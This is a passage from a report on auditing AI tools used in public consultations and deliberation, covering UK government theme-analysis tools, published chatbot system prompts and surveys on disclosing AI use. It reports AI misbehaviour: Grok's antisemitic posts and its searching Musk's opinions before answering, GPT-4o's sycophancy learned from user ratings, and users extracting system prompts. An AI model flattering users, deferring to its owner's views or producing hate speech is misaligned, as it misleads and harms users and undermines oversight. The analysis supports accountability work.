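Re-runs measure how often something happens, but a participant wants to know about the one text her group received. Re-run rates only set limits on that answer. In the earlier example, the turnout clause appeared in 40 of 100 drafts with a certain opinion included and in 25 of 100 without it. At least 15 of those 40 drafts must owe the clause to the opinion, so the chance that the opinion was decisive for any one of them is at least 15/40, or 37.5%. That chance could be as high as 100%, because the opinion may have caused the clause in some drafts and prevented it in others. If the clause had appeared in only 2 of 100 drafts without the opinion, the lower limit would be 95%, and the reviewer could reasonably tell the participant that the opinion was the reason. If it had appeared in 40 of 100 drafts either way, the lower limit would be zero.

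Using the same seed for both runs doesn't solve this problem. Deleting an opinion changes the probabilities of the words that follow, so the same random numbers can pick different words from the first sentence on.

A reviewer with the full record could establish that no participant had suggested the turnout proposal, and how often the setup produces it even when given no opinions. She could conclude that the question, the prompt and the training together supplied the idea. Her evidence would not show that the operator intended this, or why the training had this effect.

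People would know much less about why a human mediator chose a framing than about why a model did. Zaghouani's comparison of methods lists the provenance of a human-led deliberation as "memory". A facilitator can explain in the room why she wrote about turnout, and people who heard the discussion can contradict her. But her explanation may be wrong or self-serving, and there is no record of the sentences she considered and dropped. Nobody can have her write the statement another hundred times with one opinion missing. When each table has its own facilitator, though, their slants partly cancel out, while the slant of a single model used at every table does not.

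Tessler and colleagues also suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. The log would then need to keep both the original and edited drafts, along with her reason for each change. If she deletes the turnout proposal, re-running the model can reproduce the draft she started from but not her reason for the deletion.

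## Consultation and deliberation tools that have published their workings

Some organisations have already published parts of such a record for tools in use. The fullest example is Consult, which the UK government's Incubator for AI (i.AI) built to analyse responses to public consultations. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors normally read a sample, list the themes, then mark which themes each response mentions. Consult uses a language model to list the themes and match responses to them, and officials use the results when they write their report.

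Consult influences framing in a similar way to tools that draft statements for people to endorse, though it doesn't draft any itself. If a point isn't on the list of themes, nobody counts it, and an official looking at a chart of the counts may not learn that anyone raised it.

### The prompts and the code

The Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder* is the software package that does the analysis. Anyone may download, run or change it, and the prompts are in a folder of their own. The model works in stages:

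1. It rewrites the consultation question to include context, typically from a summary of the consultation's aims.
2. It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It lists the themes in batches of responses, grouped by those labels.
4. It merges the lists and removes duplicates.
5. It rewords the themes in neutral language.
6. It marks which themes each response mentions and gives a reason.

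Between the last two stages, officials can add, edit or remove themes.

The published prompts show what i.AI asked the model to do at each stage, but not everything the model received. If a department's summary described a benefit cut as "support into work", stage 1 could carry that phrase into every later stage. ThemeFinder also lets operators write their own system prompt for each consultation and set a target number of themes. Judging by the food-stamp experiment, that target could matter more than the wording of any published prompt.

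ThemeFinder works with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, so its code doesn't show which model Consult used either. The example in its instructions uses GPT-4o at temperature 0, but that is a demonstration for programmers and may not match what Consult ran.

Version 0.8.2 comes with cryptographic fingerprints of its files, a signed statement linking them to one exact version of the source code, and an entry in a public log. A reviewer can use these to confirm that the package matches the published code. No similar record shows which release a particular consultation used.

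A much better record would be easy to make. *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder*, the Incubator for AI's guide for its developers, explains how to connect an optional logging service that stores the inputs, outputs and model name of every request. It also explains that two of the team's own tests use sensitive data in i.AI's cloud storage, so outsiders can't repeat them. Outsiders could still run ThemeFinder on public comments with different system prompts, which would show how much its output generally depends on the prompt.

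### The transparency record

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which i.AI belongs to, published a record for the tool in May 2025 under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Tennison (2026) writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that the standard specifies what departments must share about algorithms in deployment. DSIT's *Consult* lists the tool as "Pre-deployment", so the department published earlier than that description requires. The record is written in plain language, gives the job title of the person responsible and includes a test in which people did better than the tool, but some of its entries are less useful.

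| Field | DSIT's entry | What an outside reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| External supplier | No | i.AI built the tool itself, although it relies on an OpenAI model on Microsoft's servers |
| Model name | GPT-4o, hosted on Azure | A product name that covers several snapshots |
| Model version | "2024-02-01 - API Version" | The version of the interface, with no snapshot |
| Link to source data | N/A | The responses used for testing aren't available |
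| Appeals | None, because the tool makes no decisions | Anyone who thinks their point was missed has to ask the department |

The model version matters most for a re-run. To use GPT-4o on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a customer sets up a "deployment" of it. An example request address in Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service REST API reference* contains the deployment's name and, separately, a dated API version. The deployment determines which model answers, and the API version determines which features the customer's program can use. Microsoft lists changes between API versions, such as support for larger file uploads.

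The date in DSIT's entry also can't be that of a GPT-4o snapshot. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* dates the first two to 13 May and 6 August 2024, so the model had not been released on 1 February. Whoever filled in the form, which asks only for a "model version", probably copied a setting labelled "version" from the program's configuration. DSIT correctly labelled the date as an API version, but the entry doesn't identify the model version.

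The omission would matter less if the deployment always used the same weights. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI in Azure AI Foundry Models model versions* describes three update policies available to customers. A deployment can move to the new default snapshot automatically, move only when its current snapshot is retired, or keep its snapshot and stop working when that snapshot is retired. Under the first policy, the model could change between two consultations, or halfway through one, without any change to the record. A reviewer would need the snapshot, the update policy and the dates of the runs. The record also omits sampling settings.

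The record is also out of date. DSIT still listed the tool as "Pre-deployment" in May 2026, although the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had tested it on a live consultation the year before. By July 2026, i.AI's project page, *Consult*, listed the phase as "Beta". That month the government opened a waiting list on a sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), ahead of a government-wide rollout planned for 2027.

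### What 125 reviewers agreed to

In 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. To help DWP decide whether to use the AI tool Consult on all the responses, 125 people checked the tool's work. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers 87,738 responses and mainly tests whether Consult attached the right themes to each one.

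The main result is an F1 score, which takes account of two kinds of mistake. Precision, *P*, is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer accepted. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool had found. The two combine as

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, and the reviewer decides on A, B and C, then precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. i.AI calculated a score for each response and averaged the scores, leaving out responses to which neither Consult nor the reviewer had assigned a theme.

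In the first phase of the evaluation, two reviewers separately checked the same 1,000 responses to each of 17 questions, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. In the second, a single reviewer checked each of 70,738 responses, and Consult's F1 score against that reviewer was 0.816. i.AI concluded that Consult agreed with people more than people agreed with one another.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed only the ticks they disagreed with. Two people who edit the same labels will usually end up closer to those labels than to each other. Suppose each reviewer changes a random 27% of responses, which is how often reviewers made changes in the second phase. Each then matches Consult exactly on 73% of responses. But both leave the ticks alone on only 53% (0.73 × 0.73), and even if they always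 made the same correction where both edited, they would match each other on only 61%. Consult would agree with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other, however good or bad its labels were. In practice, both reviewers are more likely to edit the harder responses, which would narrow the gap, but the comparison still favours the tool.

The median reviewer spent 19 seconds on a response. Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. It may have missed more than reviewers found, because noticing a missing theme takes more effort than rejecting one already ticked. i.AI could measure how carefully reviewers checked by deliberately ticking some wrong themes and counting how many they failed to remove.

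The averages include some large disagreements. An unchanged response scores 1, so an overall average of 0.816 means that the responses reviewers changed averaged only about a third.

Consult's scores can be unstable, as an annex on a second set of responses, submitted through a campaign website, shows. In the phase with two reviewers, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below the 0.48 or so they scored against each other. This is a fairer comparison than the headline one because all three scores come from the same phase. When single reviewers checked another sample, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. i.AI called the results "sufficiently encouraging". For the main responses, policy experts had given more feedback on the themes between the two phases, and the same may have happened here. If a better list of themes caused the rise, the officials who edited the list had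 more effect on the result than the model did. The change in reviewers could also have caused it, in which case the score reflects how people check more than how well Consult performs.

### The "Dip Test" and theme stability

DWP had to start generating themes before the consultation closed, so late responses might have raised points that the themes didn't cover. After the closing date, i.AI ran what it calls a theme stability check, or "Dip Test". Reviewers assessed Consult's labels on 200 responses to each question, 3,400 in all, with one reviewer per response. The F1 score was 0.849, which i.AI took as reassurance that the themes still represented the full set of responses.

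The test shows that Consult could still apply the old list. It is weaker evidence that the list was still complete, because Consult can score well on a late response that raises two old points and a new one if it finds only the old ones. How often reviewers chose "None of the above" is more relevant to completeness. They chose it for 4.5% of responses in the main evaluation, but the annex doesn't give the rate for the later sample.

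The test also does not measure whether the model would produce the same list if run again, which is the kind of stability that matters for reproduction. i.AI could check this by generating the themes five times from the same responses and publishing all five lists. Reviewers could then see which themes appear every time and which depend on chance.

i.AI also compared how the themes ranked by frequency under Consult's labels and the reviewers' labels. Themes moved by half a place on average. The comparison left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, on the reasonable grounds that small counts make ranks jump about. But a point that 4% of respondents raised could then disappear from Consult's labels altogether without affecting this measure.

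The team checked for bias by comparing F1 scores for respondents who said they had a disability (0.819) and those who said they didn't (0.815). This check is important in a consultation about disability benefits, and the result is good. But it compares labelling errors, so it wouldn't detect a list of themes whose wording favoured the government's proposals.

### What officials changed in Scotland

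The Scottish evaluation, *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail on how people shaped the list. It covers a consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult scored 0.76, and reviewers left its labels unchanged on 60% of responses. Only one person checked each response, and Consult's labels were again already ticked.

The researchers concluded that the differences had a "negligible impact" on the ranking of themes. In the question they chose as an illustration, no theme moved by more than one place. But the one-place move was at the top:

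| | Consult's count | Reviewers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Theme A | 318 | 250 |
| Theme B | 277 | 329 |

The most common concern was A under Consult's labels and B under the reviewers' labels, so a minister who read only the first paragraph of an official's summary would have seen a different framing depending on which labels the official used. The ranking changed because reviewers removed A from 84 responses and added B to 70, which suggests that they and Consult interpreted the two themes differently.

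Before the labelling began, Scottish officials spent several rounds merging, splitting and rewording the themes that Consult proposed. They split one theme covering all protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into a separate theme for each. They had the proposed list and a longer one from before the model's final merging step. Later, reviewers marked 14% of responses with an extra "Other" label. When they went back over these responses, they often found that the longer list had covered the missing points. They told the researchers that they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less.

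Consult's long list of themes corresponds to the Habermas Machine's losing drafts. If a department published it next to the final list, with a sentence explaining each deletion, an outside reviewer could see which themes officials had dropped. Themes describe what groups of people said, so publishing them would pose very little privacy risk, provided the department checked the rarest ones for identifying details. Reviewers complained that every round of changes produced new versions of the documents, so the records already exist.

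### A blind test at the Department for Transport

The Department for Transport has built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and published a more informative evaluation in December 2025. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* covers tests in which people labelled responses without seeing the tool's answers, and tests in which they corrected its labels.

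| | People worked without seeing CAT's labels | People corrected CAT's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The gap between 0.75 and 0.93 is only a rough guide to how much the score can rise when people see the labels first, because the tests used different consultations and crowdsourced workers helped to label most of the responses in the blind one. On the three questions that the department's own researchers labelled blind, CAT averaged about 0.82, still well below 0.93, but three questions with 200 responses each are a small sample. DWP's 0.816 for Consult comes from a test in which people saw the labels first, so the score would probably have been lower in a blind test.

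Most of the difference is in precision. In the blind test, people hadn't chosen about 29% of the themes that CAT attached to responses. When people saw CAT's labels first, they rejected only about 4%. People labelling from scratch may overlook themes that they would recognise if shown them, or people shown a plausible label may accept it without much thought. The evaluation doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first would suggest that human review protects the public.

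In an earlier test of Consult, according to DSIT, two policy advisers also labelled responses themselves. Each labelled 200 responses to three questions, and a senior colleague decided on the correct labels. Consult matched the senior colleague's themes 62% of the time, and the advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. The advisers matched each other only 62% of the time, so even experts often disagree about which themes a response contains.

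When people worked independently, CAT also found fewer of their themes. It found 124 of the 165 on the human lists, or 75%, compared with 90% when officials started from its list. Only half the themes it proposed in the blind test matched one on the human list. Some of the rest may have been real themes that people missed, and others may have been made up. The Department for Transport couldn't tell which, because it used another language model to judge the matches.

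The department reported that small changes to the prompts affected the results and that it had to rewrite and retest the prompts whenever it upgraded the model. It averaged its blind results on finding themes over five runs because they varied from run to run. It also tried to use the model's probabilities as a measure of confidence, but these were close to 1 for every answer, including those that reviewers judged wrong.

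Officials receive a margin of error for each theme, which the department calculates by repeatedly resampling the labelled responses. The margin estimates how much the figures would change if a different but similar set of people had replied. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model mislabelled responses or that another reasonable prompt would have produced different themes. A reader who sees "30% to 34%" may assume that the range covers both.

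An outside reviewer could check less of CAT's work than of Consult's. The department names the "Google Gemini family" but not the specific model version, and it improved the model and method between live consultations, so results from different consultations may come from different setups. In the evaluation, it said its transparency record was drafted but not yet published. Internally, the tool does keep much of what a reviewer would want. Officials can trace each final theme back to the initial ones and read the model's comment on why it merged them, and internal reviewers have to justify their decision on each theme.

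The two departments have taken different positions on how much people should check. For Consult, DSIT promised that officials "will always review the themes and how responses are sorted into them". The Department for Transport concluded that people's time is best spent reviewing the list of themes, and made formal review of the labels optional. The Scottish results give some support to the Department for Transport's view, since a missing theme caused problems that correcting individual labels couldn't fix. But if nobody reviews the labels, the public has to rely on an accuracy score from an earlier consultation, and in the blind tests CAT's score ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across questions.

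### Tools that publish what people said

The material released for the Habermas Machine and for i.AI's Consult is not enough to repeat a real session of either tool. The Habermas Machine release includes what participants wrote but not the weights of Chinchilla, so an outsider can compare a statement with the group's opinions but can't generate another set of drafts. i.AI published the instructions Consult uses to make the list of themes, but not the responses behind it.

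The basic version of Polis, an open-source discussion platform, doesn't use a language model to draft anything, so it avoids part of the problem. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. An organiser can export the statements and votes, with a marker for the statements that moderators rejected. Anyone with that file can redo the grouping and read the rejected statements. Much of an organiser's power over framing lies in these rejections. The organiser still chooses the opening statements and decides whether to publish the file.

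Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has released the code for Sensemaker, which uses a language model to sort and summarise statements like these. Its summaries link claims to the participants' comments behind them, so a reader can check a claim without re-running anything. However, a reader needs the full set of comments to find what a summary left out. As with ThemeFinder, the public code doesn't show which model snapshot a particular town used.

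The two government tools are each missing different items that a reviewer would need. Polis has less to disclose because people write all the text.

| | Consult at DWP | CAT | Polis, basic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompts for each stage are public; DWP's own additions are not | Not in the evaluation | None |
| Model snapshot | Product name only | Model family only | No language model |
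| Sampling settings | Not given | Held constant in automated tests, values not given | Not applicable |
| Participants' inputs | Not released with the evaluation | Not released with the evaluation | Statements and votes, if the organiser publishes them |
| Discarded drafts | Long list of themes, seen by officials | Initial themes, seen by officials | Rejected statements, in the same file |
| Human edits | Total labels added and removed | Summary scores and typical reasons | Moderators' decision on each statement |

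## Chatbots whose makers publish their system prompts: what outsiders found and missed

Public chatbots have provided a far larger test of prompt disclosure than any consultation tool. Millions of people use them, several have misbehaved in public, and in some cases their makers later explained why. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI publish their chatbots' system prompts. OpenAI didn't publish ChatGPT's system prompts in 2025, but outsiders often extracted them.

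### Grok and the instructions missing from the files

xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions a user who had asked about a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had circumvented its review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a monitoring team. It also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every alteration, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to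 an 'unauthorized modification'*.

There was already reason to doubt that published prompts would be enough to explain Grok's answers. In February, someone at xAI had changed the prompt to stop Grok naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. xAI removed the change, but The Decoder reports that the answers stayed softer. In April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other adjustment. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, replied "Good point" when someone asked the company to disclose those controls too.

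Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another line told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were blaming the new instructions for a shift in Grok's answers. The same day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

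To anyone reading the GitHub files, those two lines looked like the obvious cause. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who follows system prompts closely, called them his "best guess" in a post reproduced in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. He corrected himself two days later, after xAI had given a different explanation.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of the incident. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into Grok restored a set of old instructions for 16 hours. xAI found the cause through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told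 it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech.

The published files did not include Grok's old instructions. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reports that the line about not being afraid to offend doesn't appear in the published history. xAI updated the repository by hand, so it could change Grok's prompt without publishing the change. Willison recommended that the files update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. ThemeFinder's published code leaves a similar gap.

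Outsiders can't repeat xAI's ablations, and the company had some interest in blaming forgotten code rather than a line it had added on purpose. But the timing fits its account, because the published line had been in place for days and the worst posts appeared within hours of the late-night update. xAI also restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers on 15 July, so it evidently didn't regard that permission as the main cause. Even if xAI identified the right three lines, they would be only part of the explanation. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small edit to the prompt wouldn't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's training must have left Grok unusually easy to push.

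### What reporters measured with the old prompts

The published prompt history was much more useful for studying Grok's ordinary political answers. The New York Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. According to The Decoder's summary, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion.

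Times reporters asked Grok which political side had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents. The reporters also tried a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral.

This is good evidence, obtained without xAI's help, that the published instructions affected Grok's politics. Testing one model with several prompts isolates the effect of the prompt, but it can't recreate what Grok would have written in May if xAI has since altered the model, and it misses any instructions left out of the repository. If xAI's account of 8 July is right, re-running the published prompt for that day would not have reproduced the cause of the outburst.

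When reviewers of a public deliberation compare rival prompts as described earlier, they could also run the AI mediator with a single line asking for a summary, as a baseline like the business version.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the outburst, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. The app shows some of the steps a model takes, and one of them was a search of X for posts from Musk's account about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The answer was "Israel". Another user asked the same question, saw a search for Grok's own past statements and got "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports searches for Musk's views on abortion and immigration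 as well, but none when a user asked about the best type of mango.

Willison obtained the system prompt by asking Grok for it. Neither the prompt nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk. The most relevant instruction told the model to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had the information that it was "Grok 4 built by xAI" and that Musk owned xAI. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long comparison of arguments instead.

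On 15 July, xAI confirmed an explanation very close to this one. One of the triggers was therefore in the prompt, in the line giving the model's name and maker, but nobody reading that line would have predicted the searches. xAI added an instruction to reason independently of "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Two days earlier, a developer had written in a note in the prompt that a fix to the underlying model was coming.

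The search trace is better evidence than the model's written reasoning because it records what the system did. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes a reasoning step that mentions "alignment with Elon Musk's view". Models often leave such remarks out of their reasoning, but the log still shows what they searched for.

xAI fixed a second fault of this kind on the same day. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. An AI mediator with web access could pick up a campaign group's phrase in the same way, so its deliberation log should include every query and every page it retrieved.

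### ChatGPT's flattery and the wrong suspect

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline.

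An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, first blamed GPT-4o's flattery on the system message the company had launched with. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) uses copies from before and after the fix, obtained by a prompt extractor known as elder_plinius. The old prompt told the model to "match the user’s vibe", and the new one told it to avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line wasn't responsible, although the comparison had seemed to show both the cause and the remedy. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

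In its account of 2 May, OpenAI blamed training and described the prompt edit only as a way to reduce the harm quickly. Developers train a model partly by scoring its responses and adjusting it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The update had added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes may together have weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Outsiders cannot check this because they have no access to the training data or weights.

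A record of the product name and the prompt would not have shown this change. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name.

OpenAI also missed the problem in its own tests. It had no test for flattery, its other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the model anyway. This is relevant to AI mediators because the Habermas Machine also learned from users' ratings. A mediator could learn to please a group by overstating how much its members agree, and high endorsement scores wouldn't reveal that.

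### What Anthropic publishes for Claude

Anthropic publishes prompts for Claude's website and its desktop and mobile apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, which a council would normally use to build a mediator. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Willison (2026) adds in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that there are no published prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork.

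Within those limits, the archive is easy to use. It keeps dated prompts going back to July 2024, and Willison's software compares each one with the last. In September 2026 he found a long new section in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 that forbids reproducing song lyrics. It appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and he doubts that this was a coincidence. A month earlier he had quoted a paragraph from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about US export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend two models in June. The paragraph instructs Claude to give a fair account without personal opinions and to refer people to Anthropic's own statement. Because the wording is public, critics can argue about whether it favours the company.

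The same comparison can mislead. The previous model's prompt had let Claude end an abusive conversation after one warning, and the new one didn't mention this. According to an automatic summary Willison had set up, a rule against needless apologies had replaced the old procedure. But when he asked Fable 5.1, it described detailed rules for ending conversations and attributed them to a separate block of text, one of several that depend on which features are switched on. If that is right, Anthropic had kept the procedure but moved it out of public view.

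The evidence for the hidden block is the model's own answer. That answer is consistent with Anthropic's acknowledgement that it leaves some versions unpublished, but it isn't proof. Asking a model about its instructions can give misleading results. In July 2025, Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, refused to show its system prompt. He later added that a display fault might explain the refusal, and that the prompt text another user had obtained might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4's prompt.

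Operators who use an API face the same uncertainty. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 knew the current date when he hadn't supplied it, so OpenAI was adding text to his requests. Another user extracted what appeared to be the full text, which set the default level of detail in answers to 3 out of 10. Willison couldn't confirm the wording, but if it was accurate, that default could have affected how much a council's summaries included.

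In April 2026, OpenAI's published instructions for Codex, its programming tool, told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. A reader can guess that the model had been mentioning them too often, but the instruction doesn't explain why.

### How the faults came to light

| Case | What outsiders noticed first | What the prompt added |
|---|---|---|
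| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Off-topic replies | xAI hadn't started publishing prompts |
| Grok's political tilt, July 2025 | New instructions and changed answers | A way to measure the shift |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | The posts | A plausible suspect, but not the lines xAI blamed |
| Grok 4 and Musk, July 2025 | Searches in the visible trace | No instruction to consult Musk |
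| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | The replies | A leaked copy that pointed to the wrong line |
| Claude and song lyrics, September 2026 | A new section of the prompt | The rule itself |
| Claude and abusive users, September 2026 | A missing passage | A misleading sign that the procedure had gone |

People noticed the most harmful faults from the chatbots' behaviour, and only the companies could then establish the cause. The prompt was the first clue mainly when the story was about the instruction itself. These cases can't show how often any method detects faults, because the table omits faults that nobody noticed. It also omits any instruction that a company decided against because the public would read it.

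A citizens' assembly would have far fewer people to notice a fault than a public chatbot does. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time of the flattering update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a fault affects one reply in a thousand and each user gets one reply, half a million people see it in a week. An assembly with 20 tables, each reading four statements, sees 80 texts, and the chance that at least one contains the fault is about 8%. If the operator publishes all 64 drafts from each table, the chance that the fault appears in the log rises to about 72%, but someone then has to read 1,280 drafts.

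The faults in the table were also easier to recognise than a slanted framing. People notice when a chatbot praises Hitler, and thousands of them can compare screenshots. A participant who reads a fluent summary that leaves out the cost to poorer commuters has nothing to compare it with unless she looks at another group's statement.

An assembly's AI mediator is easier to test than a chatbot because it does the same narrow task every time. A reviewer can write 50 sets of invented opinions in a day and cover much of what the mediator will face, whereas nobody can anticipate everything people ask a chatbot. The operator could also open the configured mediator to the public for two weeks before the session and invite campaigners on both sides to look for faults. Some of them would probably extract the system prompt, as users did with ChatGPT, so public testing suits an operator who is willing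 to publish the prompt before submissions open.

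## What disclosure does to participants: surveys and experiments

Unlike people who choose to study a chatbot's prompt, members of a citizens' assembly read whatever the operator gives them. A notice about AI may affect whether they attend, how much they trust the result and how much the draft sways them. Researchers have measured all of these effects, though mostly outside deliberation.

An operator can tell people that a model was involved, how it was configured, or what it discarded. Studies of "AI disclosure" often don't distinguish between these, although each is useful for something different. A participant who knows that a model wrote the draft can decide how much to trust such drafts in general. If she has the system prompt, she can object to an instruction in it. If she can read the discarded drafts, she may find a point missing from the final version, such as a mention of poorer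 commuters. Nearly all the experiments tested only the disclosure that AI was involved.

### Who stays away

For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The survey randomly assigned three tasks to an AI and three to human facilitators. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and answered five questions about the deliberation's quality, such as whether it would be fair.

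Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task, and the quality rating was 0.29 points lower. These effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call these lower ratings the "AI penalty".

The penalty was larger for people more concerned about AI's risks, with each extra point of concern widening the gap in interest by 0.13. The gap comes to about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average, and about 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried. In an analysis that wasn't preregistered, respondents objected to AI summarising, structuring and aggregating opinions, which is what an AI mediator does, but rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

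The divide doesn't follow familiar ones such as education, so an assembly that balances its members by age, gender and schooling could still have too few people who are wary of AI, and nobody would notice. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI when they recruit, and balance on those too.

The result seems to conflict with the Habermas Machine experiments, in which participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experiencing AI may win people over, whereas their respondents only imagined it. They also point out that people deciding whether to accept an invitation usually have not had that experience. Both findings can be true. If wary people decline the invitation, high endorsement among participants partly reflects who chose to take part.

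### Trust in whoever discloses

The survey specified who would do each task, so it can't show what an operator would gain or lose by not disclosing AI use. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) comes closer, with 13 experiments on people who did or did not disclose using AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

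Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosure reduces trust because it makes the work seem less legitimate. Rewording the disclosure, making it mandatory, or telling people about the AI beforehand didn't prevent the loss. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but still lost some.

University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*, the researchers' own account, reports that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user discloses it. An operator who expects journalists or freedom of information requests to reveal its use of AI should therefore disclose it, even if trust is all it cares about.

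These experiments mostly concern people who are expected to do the work themselves. A student may feel cheated if a professor hands over the marking to AI, but few people imagine that a minister reads 80,000 consultation responses, so the penalty for disclosing AI use could be smaller for a government department.

### What people wanted the Department for Transport to tell them

The Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) reports on three-hour workshops that a consultancy held in London, Newport and Glasgow with 71 members of the public. The consultancy also interviewed ten people who had recently answered a consultation or written to a public body, and nine representatives of transport organisations. The research was qualitative, so it does not estimate an effect size.

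Most participants ended up comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, more so than with AI drafting replies to letters. They expected computers to be good at sorting large amounts of text, and they didn't expect a personal answer to a consultation. Their comfort depended on people checking the output and taking responsibility for it. The transport organisations had more reservations. They word their responses carefully, and one doubted that a machine could "read between the lines". They also worried that AI might disregard an important point because only one respondent had made it.

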